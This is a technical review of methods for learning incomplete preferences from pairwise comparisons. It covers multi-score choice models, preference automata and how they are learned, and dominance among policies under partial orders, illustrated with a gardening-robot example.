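Here D(δ) measures how unequal the differences are. It is the square root of the sum of (δi − m)², where m is the average difference, and for two scores it equals |δ1 − δ2| / √2. The parameters α and β describe how readily the expert calls pairs equally good or incomparable, and γ sets how strongly conflict between the scores leads to the answer "incomparable". With one score, D is always zero, and if we also rule out the answer "incomparable", the formula becomes Davidson's model of ties. Ruling out ties as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

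The probabilities below are for two scores, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

| Score differences | x is better | y is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), as for p1 against p4 | 88% | <1% | 7% | 4% |
| (1, −1), as for p2 against p3 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (6, 0) | 22% | <1% | 2% | 76% |

For the difference (3, −3), the strength of "incomparable" is 6/√2 ≈ 4.24, and e^4.24 ≈ 70. The other three answers contribute 1, 1 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so "incomparable" has a probability of about 70/73, or 95%.

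The model's prediction in the last row is wrong. Trajectory x leads by 6 on one score and ties on the other, so it is better under the multi-utility rule, but the model predicts that the expert will usually call the pair incomparable. D responds to any inequality between the differences, even when none of them favors y. Lowering γ to 0.5 fixes this by raising the probability of "x is better" to 67% and reducing that of "incomparable" to 28%, while (3, −3) still leads to "incomparable" 70% of the time.

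Drago and colleagues show that, with d scores, the model avoids this mistake if γ is below √d / (2√(d − 1)), which is about 0.71 for two scores and 0.61 for three. But γ must also be above (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)) for the model to meet the four requirements. The lower limit is 0 for two scores and 0.31 for three. At four scores the two limits coincide at 0.58, so no value of γ works, and none works for any larger number of scores.

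Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Tversky and Shafir found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. This gives some support to the model's central idea, that conflict is linked to declining to choose, but not to its particular formula for that link.

### How much data the learner needs

The paper's guarantees assume that each score is a weighted sum of k known features of the trajectory, with weights the learner must find. If the learner chooses the weights that best fit N comparisons, the KL divergence between its predicted answer probabilities and the expert's true ones has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of scores. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from two scores to three takes about 3.4 times as many comparisons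 to keep the bound the same.

The loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a local minimum instead of the best fit. Drago and colleagues also bound the error at a local minimum, but this bound has an extra term proportional to the share of pairs that the expert calls incomparable. More data doesn't shrink that term, so the guarantee is weakest for the experts who most need several scores. For two scores, they describe a procedure that avoids the extra term by solving a limited number of convex problems and taking the best solution, but they know of no efficient equivalent for three.

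The features in these guarantees add up over the steps of a trajectory, so the limit on summed rewards applies to each score. A learner whose features only count flowers can't represent Bob's preferences about order, however many scores it has. With features that record some history, two rewards are enough. The robot earns (1, 2) if it starts with tulips and (2, 1) when it first pollinates a second type. A run that meets p1 earns both, for a total of (3, 3). Runs that meet p2 earn only (2, 1), those that meet p3 earn only (1, 2), and those that meet p4 earn nothing. These totals match the table of Bob's scores.

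### What the answers reveal about the scores

Even unlimited answers don't fully determine the hidden scores. The formula depends on δ only through its sum and the product γD(δ). Comparisons therefore identify the sum of the scores, up to a constant, but not the size of the conflict between them. If we divide the conflict by four and multiply γ by four, the predictions stay the same.

This ambiguity can change the preorder. Suppose that δ = (3, −1) and γ = 0.15. The sum of the differences is 2, and the gap between them is 4, which becomes 0.6 when multiplied by γ. With δ = (1.5, 0.5) and γ = 0.6, the sum is again 2, and the gap of 1 also becomes 0.6. The predicted answers are the same in both cases, but under the multi-utility rule the trajectories are incomparable in the first and x is better in the second. Drago and colleagues fix γ in advance, so the chosen value influences which pairs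 the learned scores leave unranked. A program could avoid this by using the probabilities of the predicted answers, which don't depend on the choice of γ, and treating x as better when "x is better" is more probable than "incomparable".

With two scores, the only other ambiguity is which score is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. For example, the score differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) both add up to 3 and have the same D, √6, so the model predicts the same answers for both, whatever the value of γ. Yet x is at least as good on every score in the first case, while the scores conflict in the second.

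The learned scores still support some conclusions about policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every expected score and better on at least one. Programs often look for such policies by giving each score a weight and maximising the weighted sum. Drago and colleagues prove that, if the learned model predicts the expert's answers perfectly and the chosen γ isn't below hers, the same policies maximise the equally weighted sum whether the scores are the learned ones or the true ones. Weights close enough to equal also produce policies that are Pareto optimal for the true scores.

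With two scores, every weighting of the learned scores produces a policy that is also best for some weighting of the true scores, though the search may miss some of these policies. With three, this is guaranteed only for weights inside the circle inscribed in the triangle of possible weights, which is about 60% of the triangle's area. Outside the circle, another policy might be better on all three true scores, but by no more than a quarter of the widest range of any score. Drago and colleagues say the guarantees become vacuous beyond three scores. They conjecture that four possible answers contain too little information to identify many scores, whatever the model.

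Asking the expert for more information would remove the ambiguity. In a method by Mu, Luan and Jia that Drago and colleagues discuss, the expert sees a weighting of the objectives alongside each pair of trajectories and uses it to compare them. Other methods ask for a separate comparison on each objective. Both approaches reveal more about the individual scores, but the expert must be able to apply numerical weights in the first, or to separate her overall judgment into one for each objective in the second.

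### A test with a simulated expert

The 2026 paper's only experiment uses a grid of 5 × 5 cells. An agent moves for 20 steps and has two aims, to be in the bottom-right cell and to be near the top row. It can't do both at once, so in many pairs of trajectories, each trajectory does better on a different aim. A simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs in each of ten runs. With two scores, the learner recovered the reward for the bottom-right cell almost exactly. It also recovered the right pattern for the other reward, which falls from the top row to the bottom.

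Drago and colleagues then added a third aim, avoiding the cells next to two obstacles. Part of the penalty for being near an obstacle now appeared in the other two scores, and the score for the top row included a reward for the bottom-right cell. The theory predicts this kind of mixing when there are three scores.

The experiment illustrates the theory but provides little evidence about how the method would work with people, because the simulated expert answered according to the model itself and the learner received the correct value of γ. Drago and colleagues did not test other environments or experts who don't follow the model, and they leave both to future work.

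### Conflict, confusion and the number of scores

The method assumes that the engineer knows how many scores the expert has. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable because the engineer can choose the objectives and tell the expert about them. That works when people can list what they care about, but they can't always do this for the quality of an essay or a garden. A model with too few scores can't represent the preorder exactly. With two scores, for example, it would get some pairs wrong for the gardener who wants as many of the three types as possible, either ranking pairs she leaves open or failing to rank pairs she has ranked. An engineer could try different numbers of scores and keep the number that best predicts answers held back from training, but with four or more scores, the model can't meet the four requirements without making the mistake with one-sided leads.

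The other main assumption is that "incomparable" reflects a conflict between objectives, not missing information or an ambiguous question. The parameter β can account for some confusion if every pair is equally likely to confuse the expert, but some pairs are usually more confusing than others. For example, hidden payoffs led more of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants to answer "don't know". A learner using this model would explain those answers by moving the two gambles' scores further apart in opposite directions, and would infer a conflict that participants didn't have.

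*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that incomplete preferences over uncertain prospects can come from missing beliefs, missing tastes, or both, and that a multi-utility representation can, in theory, reflect the difference. The four answers don't contain that information, but an annotation form could collect it by asking anyone who answers "incomparable" whether more information would help.

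## Can an automaton represent the preorder, and can it be learned from comparisons?

A preference automaton can represent Bob's preorder exactly, and a program can recover that automaton from comparisons if the answers contain no errors and cover the right cases. Rahmani and Fu call this kind of automaton a preference deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and reads a sequence one event at a time. Its current state and the next event determine its next state. An ordinary deterministic finite automaton marks some states as accepting, which divides all sequences into accepted and rejected. A preference automaton instead gives every state a rank and puts the ranks in a partial order.

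A preference automaton consists of a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of possible events, a transition function δ that gives the next state, an initial state q0, a finite set of ranks O, a partial order ≽ on O, and a function λ that gives each state its rank. To compare two sequences, we run the automaton on each one from q0 and compare the ranks of the states where it ends. If the ranks are the same, the person is indifferent between the sequences. If one rank is above the other, the person strictly prefers the higher-ranked sequence. If the ranks differ and neither is above the other, the sequences are incomparable.

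The garden needs six states, which are the six situations that the reward machine kept track of.

| State | Pollinated so far | After tulips | After daisies | After orchids | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | nothing | T | D | O | p4 |
| T | only tulips | T | T+ | T+ | p3 |
| D | only daisies | M | D | M | p4 |
| O | only orchids | M | M | O | p4 |
| T+ | tulips first, then another type | T+ | T+ | T+ | p1 |
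| M | two types, starting with daisies or orchids | M | M | M | p2 |

The run "tulips, daisies" goes from N to T to T+ and ends with rank p1. The run "daisies, tulips" goes from N to D to M and ends with rank p2. The run "tulips, tulips" goes from N to T, stays there, and ends with rank p3. In Bob's order, p1 is above p2 and p3, so he prefers "tulips, daisies" to the other two runs. Neither p2 nor p3 is above the other, so those two runs are incomparable.

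Three states share the rank p4, but the automaton needs all of them because the next flower has a different effect in each. If tulips come next, a robot that has pollinated nothing moves up to p3, while one that has pollinated only daisies moves up to p2.

The machine would represent the same preorder if we replaced its four ranks with the pairs of scores from the previous section. Its advantage is that Rahmani and Fu's program learns which history matters, whereas Drago and colleagues' guarantees require somebody to supply features that record the relevant history.

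### Preferences that need too much memory

Rahmani and Fu call a preorder over sequences regular if some preference automaton represents it. Many preorders are not regular. For example, if Bob always prefers more tulips, without limit, every number of tulips needs its own rank, but a preference automaton has only finitely many ranks. If the robot's battery lasts 12 steps, the number of ranks is finite because the robot can't pollinate more than 12 times, but the automaton still needs a separate state for each count.

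A preorder with only two ranks can also require more memory than a finite automaton has. Suppose Bob only cares whether the robot pollinates tulips more often than daisies. The automaton would have to store how far ahead the tulips are, and that lead has no upper limit if runs can be any length.

### Building an automaton from written goals

Planning researchers had already designed languages for preferences about whole plans. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli express desirable properties of a plan as temporal formulas and combine them into preferences between plans. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith also use temporal formulas in *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (2011), but they attach values from an ordered scale to the formulas, which helps a planner search for the best plan.

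Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, introduced an automaton with a preference graph over its final states, so that a planner could combine it with a model of an uncertain environment. They knew of no other automaton that could be used this way and express incomplete preferences over temporal goals. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, gave every state a place in the order, so that a run has a rank whenever it stops. They assumed that the user would supply the automaton.

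The 2024 paper by Rahmani and colleagues builds the automaton from the user's formulas and a partial order over them, in four steps:

- Translate each formula into an ordinary automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that meet it.
- Run these automata side by side. A state of the combined machine lists the current state of each one, and so shows which goals a sequence has met if it stops there.
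- For each combined state, drop every goal that ranks below another goal met in the same state. The goals that remain are its top goals.
- Compare the combined states by their top goals, and give states with the same top goals the same rank.

In the garden example, "tulips, daisies" ends in a combined state where only p1's automaton accepts, and "orchids, daisies" ends in one where only p2's accepts. Since Bob prefers p1 to p2, the machine ranks the first run higher. The combined machine can be large because the numbers of states multiply. Four automata with five states each have 5^4 = 625 combinations, although in the garden the robot can reach only six. The journal version, *Preference-based probabilistic planning with partially-ordered temporal goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2026), applies the method to two robot-planning problems.

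Dropping the lower goals matters when one run can meet several goals. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner prefers a clean living room to a clean bedroom. If the battery lasts, the robot can clean both. The only top goal of that run is the living room, so the automaton treats cleaning both rooms as no better than cleaning the living room alone. An owner who prefers both has to add "both rooms" as a separate goal and rank it highest.

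The 2024 comparison rule can also rank a run that achieves only one of two goals above a run that achieves both, if the user can't compare the goals. Under this rule, run x is at least as good as run y if every top goal of x is at least as good as some top goal of y. Suppose that Bob had written the goals "some tulips" and "some daisies" and couldn't compare them. A run with only tulips has one top goal, "some tulips", which is also a top goal of a run with both flowers, so the first run is at least as good as the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because the second run also has the top goal "some daisies", which is not at least as good as "some tulips". The rule therefore ranks pollinating only tulips strictly above pollinating both.

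Bob could avoid this result by adding "both flowers" as a preferred goal. Alternatively, the rule could require that, for every top goal of y, x has a top goal at least as good. This version is still transitive and ranks the run with both flowers higher. The goals p1 to p4 don't raise the issue because every run meets exactly one of them.

Kulkarni and Fu's 2022 rule leaves the two runs incomparable, but it is not always transitive. It ranks x above y if some top goal of x beats some top goal of y and no top goal of y beats any of x's. Take a person who prefers goal A to C and goal E to F but can't rank any other pair of the four. The rule ranks a run that meets only A above a run that meets only C and E, and ranks that run above one that meets only F. But it leaves the first and last runs incomparable, so the relation is not a preorder.

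### Learning the automaton from labeled pairs

Writing formulas in temporal logic takes training, so Rahmani and Fu's 2025 method learns from comparisons instead. Its input is pairs of sequences, called words, and each pair is labeled as strict preference (1), indifference (0) or incomparability (⊥). The method has to infer both the goals and the order over them.

The demonstration of the method uses words made of the letters a and b. The program has to recover an automaton with four states, which record whether the word so far contains an odd or even number of each letter.

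| Number of a's | Number of b's | Shortest word that leads there | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | the empty word | blue |
| odd | even | a | orange |
| even | odd | b | orange |
| odd | odd | ab | green |

Blue and green are both above orange, and they are incomparable with each other.

The program begins by sorting the words in the sample into groups. It connects two words if their comparison has the label 0, and it puts all words that are connected, directly or through other words, into one group. The example has three groups. The orange one contains a, aba, abb, baa and bbb, the blue one contains aa, bb and aabb, and the green one contains ba, abaa and abbb. The program has the information that the groups are different, but not which color each one is.

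It then ranks one group above another if some word in the first is strictly preferred to some word in the second. The label on bb and abb, for example, puts the blue group above the orange one. Any further rankings follow by transitivity.

The next step is to build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the words in the sample, including the empty word and the complete words. In the example, the tree has 15 states. Eleven correspond to words in the sample and take the rank of their word's group. The other four (the empty word, b, ab and aab) have no rank yet.

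The tree is consistent with every answer, but it can't rank a word that isn't in it. To generalise, the program goes through the states from the shortest word to the longest and tries to merge each one with an earlier state, treating the two as the same memory. If the merged state leads to two different states on the same letter, the program must merge those too, and so on down the tree. It rejects the original merge if any of these steps would combine two states with different ranks.

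| Attempted merge | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a with the empty word | rejected | another a would lead both to an orange state and to aa, which is blue |
| b with the empty word | rejected | the letter a would lead both to a (orange) and to ba (green) |
| b with a | rejected | the letter a would lead both to aa (blue) and to ba (green) |
| aa with the empty word | accepted | aab joins b and aabb joins bb, and no ranks conflict |
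| ab with the empty word, a or b | rejected | for example, two more a's lead from the empty word to a blue state but from ab to a green one |
| ba with ab | accepted | baa joins aba |
| bb with the empty word | accepted | bbb joins b, which becomes orange |
| aba with b | accepted | abaa joins ab |
| abb with a | accepted | abbb joins ab |

The program does not merge two states just because they have the same rank. Both a and aba are orange, but another a leads from the first to a blue state and from the second to a green one, so the program keeps them separate.

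The 15 states become four, which match the states of the original automaton. Rahmani and Fu's implementation took 0.074 seconds on average.

The program forms the groups from the label 0 and orders them from the label 1. It treats two groups as incomparable whenever no chain of strict preferences connects them. A ⊥ label can affect the result only by bringing a new word into the tree. The learning algorithm therefore loses the data format's distinction between a pair that Bob can't rank and a pair that nobody asked him about. It could preserve the distinction by treating such groups as incomparable only if a ⊥ label connects them, and marking them as unknown otherwise.

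### Why finding the smallest automaton is hard

Many automata can fit the same answers, and the smallest is a natural choice because it assumes the least memory. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given sample is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general way to find the smallest one.

The first half of the proof is that a program can quickly check any proposed automaton by running both words of each pair through it and comparing the resulting ranks with the label.

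To prove that finding one is hard, Rahmani and Fu start from a similar problem for ordinary automata, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1978. The problem is to decide whether an automaton with at most k states can accept every word on one list and reject every word on another. Rahmani and Fu turn the two lists into a preference sample by labeling any two words from the same list as indifferent and each word on the accept list as strictly preferred to each word on the reject list.

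We can turn an ordinary automaton that solves the original problem into a preference automaton of the same size by giving its accepting states a high rank and the others a low rank. Conversely, in any preference automaton that fits the sample, all words on the accept list end with one rank and all words on the reject list end with a lower one. Marking the states with the higher rank as accepting gives an ordinary automaton that solves the original problem. A fast method for preference automata would therefore also solve Gold's problem quickly.

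This sample has only two ranks and no incomparable pair, so the problem is hard even when a person can rank everything. The program still has to identify which parts of the history matter. By contrast, finding the fewest scores that represent a preorder is hard because of its incomparable pairs, since a complete preorder on a finite set never needs more than one score.

### Which answers are enough

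Rahmani and Fu's algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds the smallest automaton when the sample is what they call characteristic. They define this using the shortest word that leads to each state. For the two-letter automaton, these are the empty word, a, b and ab. Adding one letter to each in every possible way, and including the empty word, gives the nucleus, a set of words that together use every transition. Here it has nine words. A sample is characteristic if it meets four conditions:

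- Every word in the nucleus is the beginning of some word in the sample, or the whole of it.
- Whenever one of the shortest words and a word in the nucleus lead to different states, some ending, added to both, produces two words in the sample that the answers show are not equally good.
- At least one word in the sample ends in each state.
- For any two words in the sample, the answers imply the correct relation between them, directly or through other answers.

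The second condition prevents false merges. The fourth makes sure that the groups and their order are right.

If the sample is characteristic, the algorithm recovers the smallest automaton that represents the person's preferences. Its running time grows with m³|Σ|² + |S|³, where m is the total length of the words, |Σ| is the number of possible events and |S| is the number of comparisons.

A characteristic sample can be very small. For the garden, 22 comparisons are enough. The garden's automaton has six states and three types of event, so its nucleus has 6 × 3 + 1 = 19 words. We also need two longer words, "daisies, daisies, orchids" and "orchids, orchids, daisies", to show that a second flower of the same type doesn't take the robot back to the state where it has pollinated nothing. These 21 words fall into four groups. Seventeen "equally good" answers can connect the words within the groups,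 four strict preferences order the groups, and one ⊥ answer records that p2 and p3 are incomparable.

A user who doesn't already know the automaton can't choose those 22 or check whether a sample is characteristic. If the answers contain no errors, the learned automaton agrees with all of them even when it is wrong, because every merge preserves the ranks that the answers imply. To find out whether it is wrong, a user would have to test it on comparisons that the program hasn't seen.

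### The garden experiments

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on random samples from the garden's automaton. At each step in generating a word, they added tulips, daisies or orchids, or stopped, each with a probability of 25%. A program then labeled comparisons between the words without error. In one experiment it compared each word with a third of the others, and in another with half. They drew ten samples of each size.

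They report the number of words but not the number of comparisons. The comparison totals in the table are estimates based on the assumption that each comparison counts for both of its words. If each comparison counts for only one word, the totals could be up to twice as high.

| Words | Comparisons with a third of the others | Automata recovered | Comparisons with half of the others | Automata recovered |
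|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 410 | 1 of 10 | 610 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 3 of 10 | 2,500 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6,600 | 6 of 10 | 10,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 15,000 | 3 of 10 | 22,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 400 | 27,000 | 4 of 10 | 40,000 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 | 42,000 | 4 of 10 | 62,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 8 of 10 | 90,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 700 | 82,000 | 9 of 10 | 122,000 | 10 of 10 |

The algorithm recovered the automaton from every characteristic sample, as the theorem predicts, and from a few other samples. But for a preorder with four ranks, recovering the automaton nine times out of ten took at least 10,000 comparisons. One person would need about 28 hours to supply them at ten seconds each.

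The total number of comparisons doesn't fully explain the results. With about 40,000 comparisons, the algorithm succeeded in all ten samples of 400 words but in only four of the ten samples of 500 words, which had slightly more comparisons in total but fewer per pair of words.

The likely reason is that some goals have very few words in the sample. Among the samples of 300 to 700 words in which each word was compared with a third of the others, every sample that was not characteristic failed because of the fourth condition. Words for p3 contain only tulips, and each extra tulip makes such a word four times rarer, so even a large sample contains few of them. The program groups them together only if a chain of "equally good" answers connects them. With four such words, the probability of a connected chain is about 28% if each pair has a one-in-three chance of being compared, and 59% if the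 chance is one in two.

If no chain connects "tulips, tulips, tulips" to "tulips", the program gives them different ranks. If no strict preference connects them either, it labels them incomparable, even though Bob considers them equally good and was never asked to compare them.

Computing time was a smaller problem. In the experiment with a third of the others, it rose from 0.55 seconds for 200 words to 29 seconds for 700, about 53 times as long for 3.5 times as many words. This was manageable for the garden, but a robot with dozens of event types and longer runs could need far more words. The program also has to start over whenever a new answer arrives.

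### One wrong answer

The algorithm has no protection against errors, and some do much more damage than others. A mistaken ⊥ label usually has no effect, because the program ignores it if other answers rank the pair. A mistaken "equally good" between one p2 run and one p3 run makes the automaton treat every p2 run as exactly as good as every p3 run. A single strict preference between such runs puts one whole group above the other, so if Bob gave in to pressure just once and picked a winner between two runs he couldn't rank, the learned preorder would be complete.

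Other errors make the answers inconsistent. If Bob once marks a p4 run as better than a p1 run by mistake, then p1 is above p4 and p4 is above p1, so the relation over groups is no longer a partial order. The algorithm has no step that resolves this conflict. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 100 wrong answers.

Asking each question several times would help if the errors were independent. If Bob gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong about 0.12% of the time. A well-chosen sample of 22 comparisons would then take 110 questions and have a 97% chance of containing no errors. A random sample of 10,000 would take 50,000 questions and still contain about 12 errors. Repetition doesn't help if Bob picks the same side of an incomparable pair every time out of habit.

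*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses noise for reward machines, which rank every pair of runs.

### Choosing the questions

Rahmani and Fu name active learning, in which the program chooses which pairs to ask about, as future work. The gap between 22 comparisons and 10,000 suggests that active learning could require far fewer comparisons. Active learners already exist for simpler preferences. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* studies one that asks how two sequences compare and whether its current automaton is correct. It could learn an automaton that labels driving maneuvers as safe, risky, dangerous or fatal, but its teacher must have a complete preorder.

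*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that can ask either whether a single sequence is good or which of two sequences is better. The algorithm takes into account the effort each type of question requires. Each time the relative effort assigned to good-or-bad questions was doubled, the algorithm replaced each one it dropped with about two comparisons on average. It learns a single set of good sequences and assumes that no bad sequence is ever preferred to a good one, so it cannot represent two incomparable goals.

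A program could also get comparisons without asking for them. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives them from moments when a person takes over from a robot. Its method treats the person's correction as better than the behavior it replaced, and uses the timing of the intervention to infer further comparisons among the robot's earlier actions. It then uses these comparisons to learn value functions, which assign numbers. A correction can show that the person preferred one behavior to another, but not that two behaviors were incomparable.

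### Finding the events

The learning algorithm also assumes that someone has turned each recording into a list of events. A word such as "tulips, daisies" leaves out the robot's position, its speed and the weather. If Bob cared about the time of day, comparisons between these words could not reveal that, because the alphabet has no event for the time of day. Two recordings that differ only in the time of day would become the same word, so the automaton would have to rank them as equally good.

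*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tackles this problem for reward machines by using sequences of the environment's raw states to infer both the machine's transitions and the labels that turn states into events. It expresses the task as a satisfiability problem, which involves determining whether any assignment of values meets a list of logical constraints. Some constraints require a pair of trajectories to end in different memory states, much as a conflict of ranks prevents a merge in Rahmani and Fu's algorithm. But the method learns from a policy's behavior rather than a person's comparisons, so it doesn't learn a preorder.

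Another approach avoids the search for states by asking an expert to write the temporal formula. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses preferences to learn how much weight each part of the formula should have. The method worked on a robot-navigation task and on ranking drivers from Formula 1 data, which are more varied tests than a single garden. However, the weighted formula gives each trajectory one number, so the method can capture the order of events but cannot represent two trajectories as incomparable.

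## How can an agent choose when some outcomes are not comparable?

An agent can start by rejecting every policy that is worse than some other available policy under all assignments of numbers to outcomes that fit the person's preferences. Many policies usually remain. The agent needs another rule to pick one, and most such rules settle comparisons that the person left open.

### From trajectories to policies

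A ranking of trajectories is not enough to rank policies when chance events, such as rain or a bird, may interfere. Choosing a policy then means choosing a lottery over trajectories, and two scoring functions that rank the trajectories identically can rank the lotteries differently.

The problem arises even if a person can rank every trajectory. In an example from Drago and colleagues, t1 is better than t2, and t2 is better than t3. A steady policy leads to t1 or t2 with equal probability. A risky policy leads to t1 80% of the time and to t3 20% of the time. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 fit the ranking and give the steady policy an expected score of 3 and the risky policy 3.2. Scores of 4, 2 and −2 also fit the ranking, but they lower the risky policy's expected score to 2.8.

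Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy weakly dominates another only if its expected score is at least as high under every score that fits the ranking. They prove that this can be checked without trying all of the infinitely many such scores, by adding up each policy's probabilities from the best trajectory to the worst. One policy weakly dominates another exactly when its running total is never lower. The running totals are 50%, 100% and 100% for the steady policy and 80%, 80% and 100% for the risky one, so neither weakly dominates the other.

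The test works because an expected score depends only on these totals, the worst score and the gaps between scores. With three trajectories, it equals

u(t3) + (u(t2) − u(t3)) · P(t1 or t2) + (u(t1) − u(t2)) · P(t1).

The ranking requires both gaps to be positive but doesn't limit their size, so a policy with a lower total at some point in the list will have the lower expected score if the gap at that point is large enough.

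### Three ways to compare lotteries

When some outcomes are incomparable, we can compare the probabilities of upward-closed sets of outcomes, since there is no single ranked list along which to add up probabilities. A set is upward-closed if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every outcome that is at least as good. In the garden, {p1, p2} is upward-closed, but {p2} is not, because it leaves out p1, which is better than p2.

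Rahmani and colleagues compare policies using three stochastic orders, which are ways of ranking lotteries over partly ordered outcomes. They take all three from a 1987 paper by William Massey. In each, one lottery dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every set on a list and more to at least one. The lists differ:

- The weak order uses one set for each outcome, containing that outcome and everything at least as good.
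- The weak* order also uses one set for each outcome, containing everything except that outcome and whatever it is at least as good as.
- The strong order uses every upward-closed set.

Suppose Bob's robot has two plans. The bold plan leads to p1, p2, p3 and p4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. For the cautious plan, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Set of outcomes | Bold plan | Cautious plan | Orders that check the set |
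|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | weak, strong |
| p1 or p2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | weak, weak*, strong |
| p1 or p3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | weak, weak*, strong |
| p1, p2 or p3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | weak*, strong |

The bold plan dominates under the weak order, even though it ends in the worst outcome 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the cautious plan. The cautious plan dominates under the weak* order, and neither plan dominates under the strong order. Rahmani and colleagues give another example in which the weak and weak* orders produce opposite rankings, so the reversal is not specific to the numbers used here.

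Bob's preferences over the four goals are compatible with either plan. Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 respect all his strict preferences and give the bold plan the higher expected score, 1.4 to 1.3, but scores of 3, 2, 2 and 0 also respect them and favor the cautious plan, 1.7 to 1.6. The weak order ranks one plan above the other only because it leaves out the chance of avoiding p4, and the weak* order does so only because it leaves out the chance of p1 alone. Choosing either order therefore adds an attitude to risk that Bob hasn't expressed.

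The strong order adds no such attitude. It never rejects a policy that passes either of the other tests, because a policy that dominates under the strong order also dominates under the other two. It therefore rules out fewer policies, and Rahmani and colleagues describe its results as conservative. The first version of their method used only the weak order, so it would have ranked the bold plan higher.

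### Is dominance hard to check?

For partial orders, Drago and colleagues require a dominating policy to do at least as well as the policy it dominates under every set of scores that represents the order. They prove that this is equivalent to passing the running-total test on every linear extension. But a partial order on n trajectories can have up to n! linear extensions, so checking each one is impractical. Drago and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

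A standard network-flow calculation seems to refute the conjecture, at least when the order and the probabilities are given as explicit lists. If we cut a linear extension at any point, the part above the cut is upward-closed. Conversely, every upward-closed set is the top part of some linear extension, because we can list its members first and everything else after them. The theorem's condition is therefore the same as weak dominance under the strong order, which requires every upward-closed set to have at least as much probability under the dominating distribution as under the other.

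There can still be too many upward-closed sets to list. Ten mutually incomparable outcomes have 2^10 = 1,024 of them, and each further outcome doubles the number. But we can check them all at once by trying to turn the cautious plan's probabilities into the bold plan's, moving probability only from an outcome to one at least as good. The bold plan dominates the cautious one exactly when this is possible.

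Suppose we try to turn the cautious plan into the bold plan by moving probability only to outcomes at least as good. Probability that starts in a set S must then end in T, the set of all outcomes at least as good as some member of S. The attempt fails if, for some S, the cautious plan puts more probability in S than the bold plan puts in T. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a basic result about networks, this is the only way it can fail.

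In the garden, the bold plan assigns probability 0.4 to p4. The cautious plan assigns only 0.3 to it, and no probability can move down from the better outcomes, so at most 0.9 of the total can reach its destination. The bottleneck also identifies the set that causes the failure, {p1, p2, p3}, to which the bold plan assigns 0.6 and the cautious plan 0.7.

With n trajectories, the network has at most about n² links, and standard algorithms solve it in time proportional to about n³. This is polynomial in the number of trajectories, the measure Drago and colleagues use for complete rankings. The problem may still be hard if the input is a compact description, such as a set of rules that generates billions of trajectories. A preference automaton often avoids this difficulty because all trajectories with the same rank are equally good, so the test needs only the probability of each rank, and the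 garden has four ranks.

### When a best policy exists

Instead of only ruling out dominated policies, an agent could look for a policy that is at least as good as every other. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) answers whether finding such a policy requires a reward when the agent has complete preferences over lotteries. The paper calls a policy optimal if it is at least as good as any other from every situation the agent can reach.

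Complete, transitive preferences do not guarantee that a single policy is best at every moment. In one counterexample, the agent acts twice, and a random observation follows each action. The agent prefers to avoid a certain action, except in lotteries whose trajectories all begin in one particular way, where it prefers to use it. At the start, several beginnings are still possible, so the best plan never uses the action. If that one beginning then occurs, every remaining trajectory shares it and the best continuation uses the action, so no policy is best at both moments.

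A condition called consistency rules out such cases. It requires that if lottery B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any third lottery is at least as good as A mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that complete, consistent preferences always have an optimal policy that does not randomise. The proof works backward from the last step, choosing a best action in each situation. Consistency guarantees that improving what happens later never makes the earlier lottery worse.

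Preferences can be represented by the expected sum of a reward, even one that depends on the whole history, only if they meet the stronger von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Colaço Carr and colleagues give tie-breaking as an example of preferences that have an optimal policy but no reward. Suppose the robot should maximise the chance of reaching p1, and use the chance of avoiding p4 only to choose between policies that are equally likely to reach p1. A reward would have to let some gain in the chance of avoiding p4 make up for a small loss in the chance of reaching p1, but these preferences rule out any such trade-off.

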